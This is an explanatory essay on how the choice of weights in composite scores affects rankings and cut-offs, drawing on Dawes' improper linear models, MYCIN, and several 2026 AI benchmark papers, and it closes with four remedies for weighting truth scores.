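The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended arbitrary weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), arguing that the exact weights in a prediction formula often matter little. In one example, the task was to predict faculty ratings of graduate students at the University of Oregon from their applications. The admissions committee's judgments correlated at 0.19 with the later ratings. Weights fitted by regression reached 0.38 on new students, and equal weights reached 0.48.

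Equal weights can outperform fitted weights because fitted weights also fit the noise in a small sample. Equal weights seldom do much worse because weighted sums of positively correlated components are similar to one another. Dawes' result depends on someone choosing relevant components, knowing the direction of each and putting them on comparable scales. CRED-1's released data fail the second condition for popularity, whose direction is the reverse of the one in the paper.

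A test of MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules, supports the same view. Medical experts estimated a certainty factor for each rule. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN multiplied their doubts (one minus each factor) and subtracted the product from one. Critics objected that nobody could justify a factor of 0.7 over one of 0.6. William Clancey and Greg Cooper therefore rounded the factors to coarser and coarser scales and reran ten cases, as Buchanan and Shortliffe report in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984). With four values (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), five of the ten cases kept both the same list of likely organisms and the same treatment. With three values (0, 0.5 and 1), nine of the ten lists changed, but seven of the treatments stayed the same.

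The MYCIN result comes from only ten cases and depends heavily on the task. One antibiotic can cover several organisms, so MYCIN's diagnosis could change while its advice stayed the same. If a program publishes every claim whose truth score passes a cut-off, any change that moves a score across the cut-off changes what is published. Dawes' evidence is also limited, because a correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low. It supports using simple weights to rank claims, but not treating the combined score as a probability.

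### What other weights would have done to recent rankings

Several benchmark papers from 2026 recalculated their results with different weights. These papers aren't about truth scores, but their weighted sums work the same way.

Changing the formula often barely affected the order of the models. *Skill-Use* varied its main weight, 0.7 by default, from 0.25 to 0.75 and reports stable rankings. When Cao and colleagues left out each of their nine metrics in turn, the top three models stayed the same. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, never fell below 0.974. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioral experiments, found the same order under four sets of weights, including one that ignored two of the three components.

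The choice of formula can change the ranking of models with similar scores. In Liu and Ren's test, every composite rule produced the same top four models and the same bottom two, but the order within the top three could change. Giving more weight to the component that measures how much of an answer expresses the model's own view moved Gemma 3 27B from third to second, and using that component alone put it first. Liu and Ren therefore decline to name a winner.

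The top place was even less secure on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests for 4,576 open models. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. Even when the weights were kept close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of the draws, although the six tests largely agree. Dropping one test, which had a correlation of 0.96 with another, left the overall order almost intact (τ = 0.946) but moved the leader to fourth place. With thousands of models on the leaderboard, the best few have such close scores that small changes reorder them.

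Two rankings can also correlate highly over a whole list but poorly within one part of it. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by the digital and linguistic resources available for them. Among languages with any resources, the ranking under equal weights had a correlation of 0.959 with the original. Among languages that originally scored between 10 and 20, the correlation was only 0.220. The share of all languages scoring below 10 fell from 73.6% to 68.5%, so the change in weights alone would move about 400 languages across that line. If a funding program used a score of 10 as its cutoff, the formula would decide the outcome for these languages.

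In two of the papers, other weights would have changed a main conclusion. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested how well 37 language models imitate real people's answers to a workplace survey. Weighting the score's five components equally gave almost the same ranking as the original weights, with a correlation of 0.99, but counting only two components lowered the correlation to 0.50. Under the original weights, the best language model and a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents scored about the same, at 0.81 and 0.82. Under weights that favor the language models' strengths, the language model led by 0.796 to 0.704. Whether a language model beats simple statistics therefore depends on what the imitation is needed for.

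StoreBench is the other example. The table compares the human experts with the best model under three sets of weights for business results, reliability and continuity. The human scores in the last two columns are calculated from the published components.

| | Weights 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 (original) | Weights 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | Business only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.708 | 0.777 | 0.599 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.614 |

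Raghuvanshi and colleagues report that human experts outscored every model. The humans were more reliable, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned slightly more. The score counts business results about three and a half times as much as reliability. Shifting just 0.08 of the weight from reliability to business results would raise that to about six times and put DeepSeek-V4-Pro ahead. The rules also contributed to the human lead of 0.008, because participants could retry a task once and their score uses one selected result per task, while the models' scores average three attempts.

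Changing the weights moved the models' scores much more than their ranking. Under the second set of weights, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini 3.8 Flash, and no other models change places. DeepSeek's average score ranges from 0.614 to 0.748 depending on the weights, so with a pass mark of 0.72, which StoreBench uses for one task, it would fail under the original weights and pass under the second set. Raghuvanshi and colleagues didn't recalculate pass rates because they had set the pass marks for the original weights.

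Decisions other than the weights sometimes mattered more. In *CogArena*, which models placed second to fourth depended on whether the average included sessions in which some results couldn't be measured. When Cao and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.989, but Claude Opus 4.6's grade for correct final answers fell from 2.65 to 1.93 out of 5. They advise readers to use the scores only for comparisons under the same grader.

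### When weights matter

Most of these results are explained by the arithmetic of a score of the form *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*, where *w* is between 0 and 1. A model that beats another on both *A* and *B* scores higher whatever the value of *w*. Changing *w* can reverse the order of a pair only when each member is better on one component, as with the human experts and DeepSeek. The more closely the components agree, the fewer such pairs there are.

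Raising *w* by 0.1 changes a score's level by 0.1 × (*A* − *B*), so the change depends on the gap between the two components' levels, not on their correlation. In *Skill-Use*, changing the weights moved the scores by far less than the differences between groups of models, which suggests that its two components had similar levels.

The next table compares equal weights with weights of 3 to 1 for two components with the same standard deviation. The last two columns assume means of 0.8 and 0.5, in that order.

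| Correlation between components | Correlation between the two scores | Mean score, equal weights | Mean score, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.725 |

In the first row, the two formulas rank claims almost identically. But assuming that scores follow a bell curve and each component has a standard deviation of 0.1, a cut-off of 0.7 lets through 30% of the claims with equal weights and 60% with the other weights. The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal to someone who accepts everything above 0.7, but hardly at all to someone who reviews the lowest-scoring tenth of the claims.

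Even when a score's components agree, changing the formula can change which model ranks first if many models have close scores, as the Open LLM Leaderboard shows. A cut-off can still be used after the weights change if the developer resets it on labeled answers, as conformal factuality requires.

Verification, source reliability and confidence are worth combining in a truth score because each can catch errors that the others miss. For example, a falsehood that the model has learned has high confidence but may get a low verification score. The choice of weights matters most for claims like this, where the components disagree, and these are also the claims for which a combined score should be most useful.

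### Four remedies

Fitting a logistic regression to verified claims sets the weights from evidence instead of opinion and produces a probability. The units of the components don't matter, because the fit compensates if someone reports confidence out of 100 instead of 1. The method needs labeled data, and the fit may fail when the topic changes.

Fitted weights aren't certain to rank better. Massoud and Ahmadi fitted weights to predict how well language software works in each language and compared rank correlations on four tasks:

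| Predictor | Translation | Finding matching sentences | Inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Equal weights | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Best single component | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

Fitted weights beat equal weights on three of the four tasks, but the best single component beat both on all four. The comparison somewhat favors the single component, because it was chosen after the results were known, while the fitted weights were tested on languages left out of the fit. Even so, the result suggests that adding components can make a score worse.

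With few labels, a sensible compromise is to weight the components equally and fit only the two parameters of Platt scaling. If the components agree, equal weights will rank outputs almost as well as fitted ones. Arbitrary weights distort the levels of the scores most, and Platt scaling corrects these.

Weights calculated from the components alone still need to be checked against outcomes. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates the quality of benchmarks, uses a method called CRITIC that gives more weight to components that vary widely and have low correlations with the others. These weights were stable, changing by at most 1.8 percentage points when the index added 16 models and 27 benchmarks. But stability doesn't make them suitable for a truth score, because CRITIC can give the most weight to a component that contains no information. If two informative components had a correlation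 of 0.8 with each other, and a third consisted of random numbers with the same spread, CRITIC would give the informative ones 27% each and the random numbers 45%.

**Deriving weights from the cost of errors.** Some weights express what a mistake costs, and no data on truth can determine them. For a long answer, each claim's weight can be the harm it would do if false. Suppose a wrong drug dose costs 50 units and a wrong date costs 1, and two answers each contain one dose and five dates:

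| | Probability that the dose is right | Probability that each date is right | Mean probability | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 2.5 + 2.0 = 4.5 |
| Answer B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 |

Equal weights strongly favor B, the more dangerous answer. Costs also determine cut-offs. If a human check costs $2 and always finds the error, and publishing a false claim costs $50, checking is worthwhile when 50 × (1 − *p*) exceeds 2, that is, when *p* is below 0.96. Both calculations need calibrated probabilities, so this remedy depends on the first one and can't fix a raw weighted sum. The answers also vary with each user's costs, which a single score published for everybody can't fully include.

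A system can report the components separately, as Full Fact does with its five criteria. A reader who sees 0.9 for verification, 0.4 for source reliability and 0.8 for confidence knows that the source is the problem and can look for a better one. A total of 0.70 would hide this. Separate scores also require no labelled data and no agreement about how serious each kind of error is. But software that has to accept or reject a claim still needs a rule, and readers without one will make up their own weights. One option is to require a minimum score for each component, such as 0.5. The claim above would then fail because of its source, however high its confidence score. This avoids weights but requires a cut-off for every component, and the cut-offs can be just as arbitrary as weights.

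**Publishing a sensitivity range.** A developer who can't justify one set of weights can show the results of many. If each of the three components gets a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, the claim's weighted mean lies between 0.62 and 0.77. The claim passes a cut-off of 0.6 under all these weights, but whether it passes a cut-off of 0.7 depends on the weights chosen, so in that case it should go to a reviewer. This method needs only the component scores, and it would have revealed the narrow human lead in StoreBench at once. It is also the weakest of the four remedies, because a claim that scores between 0.62 and 0.77 under every reasonable set of weights may still belong to a group of claims of which only 40% are true.
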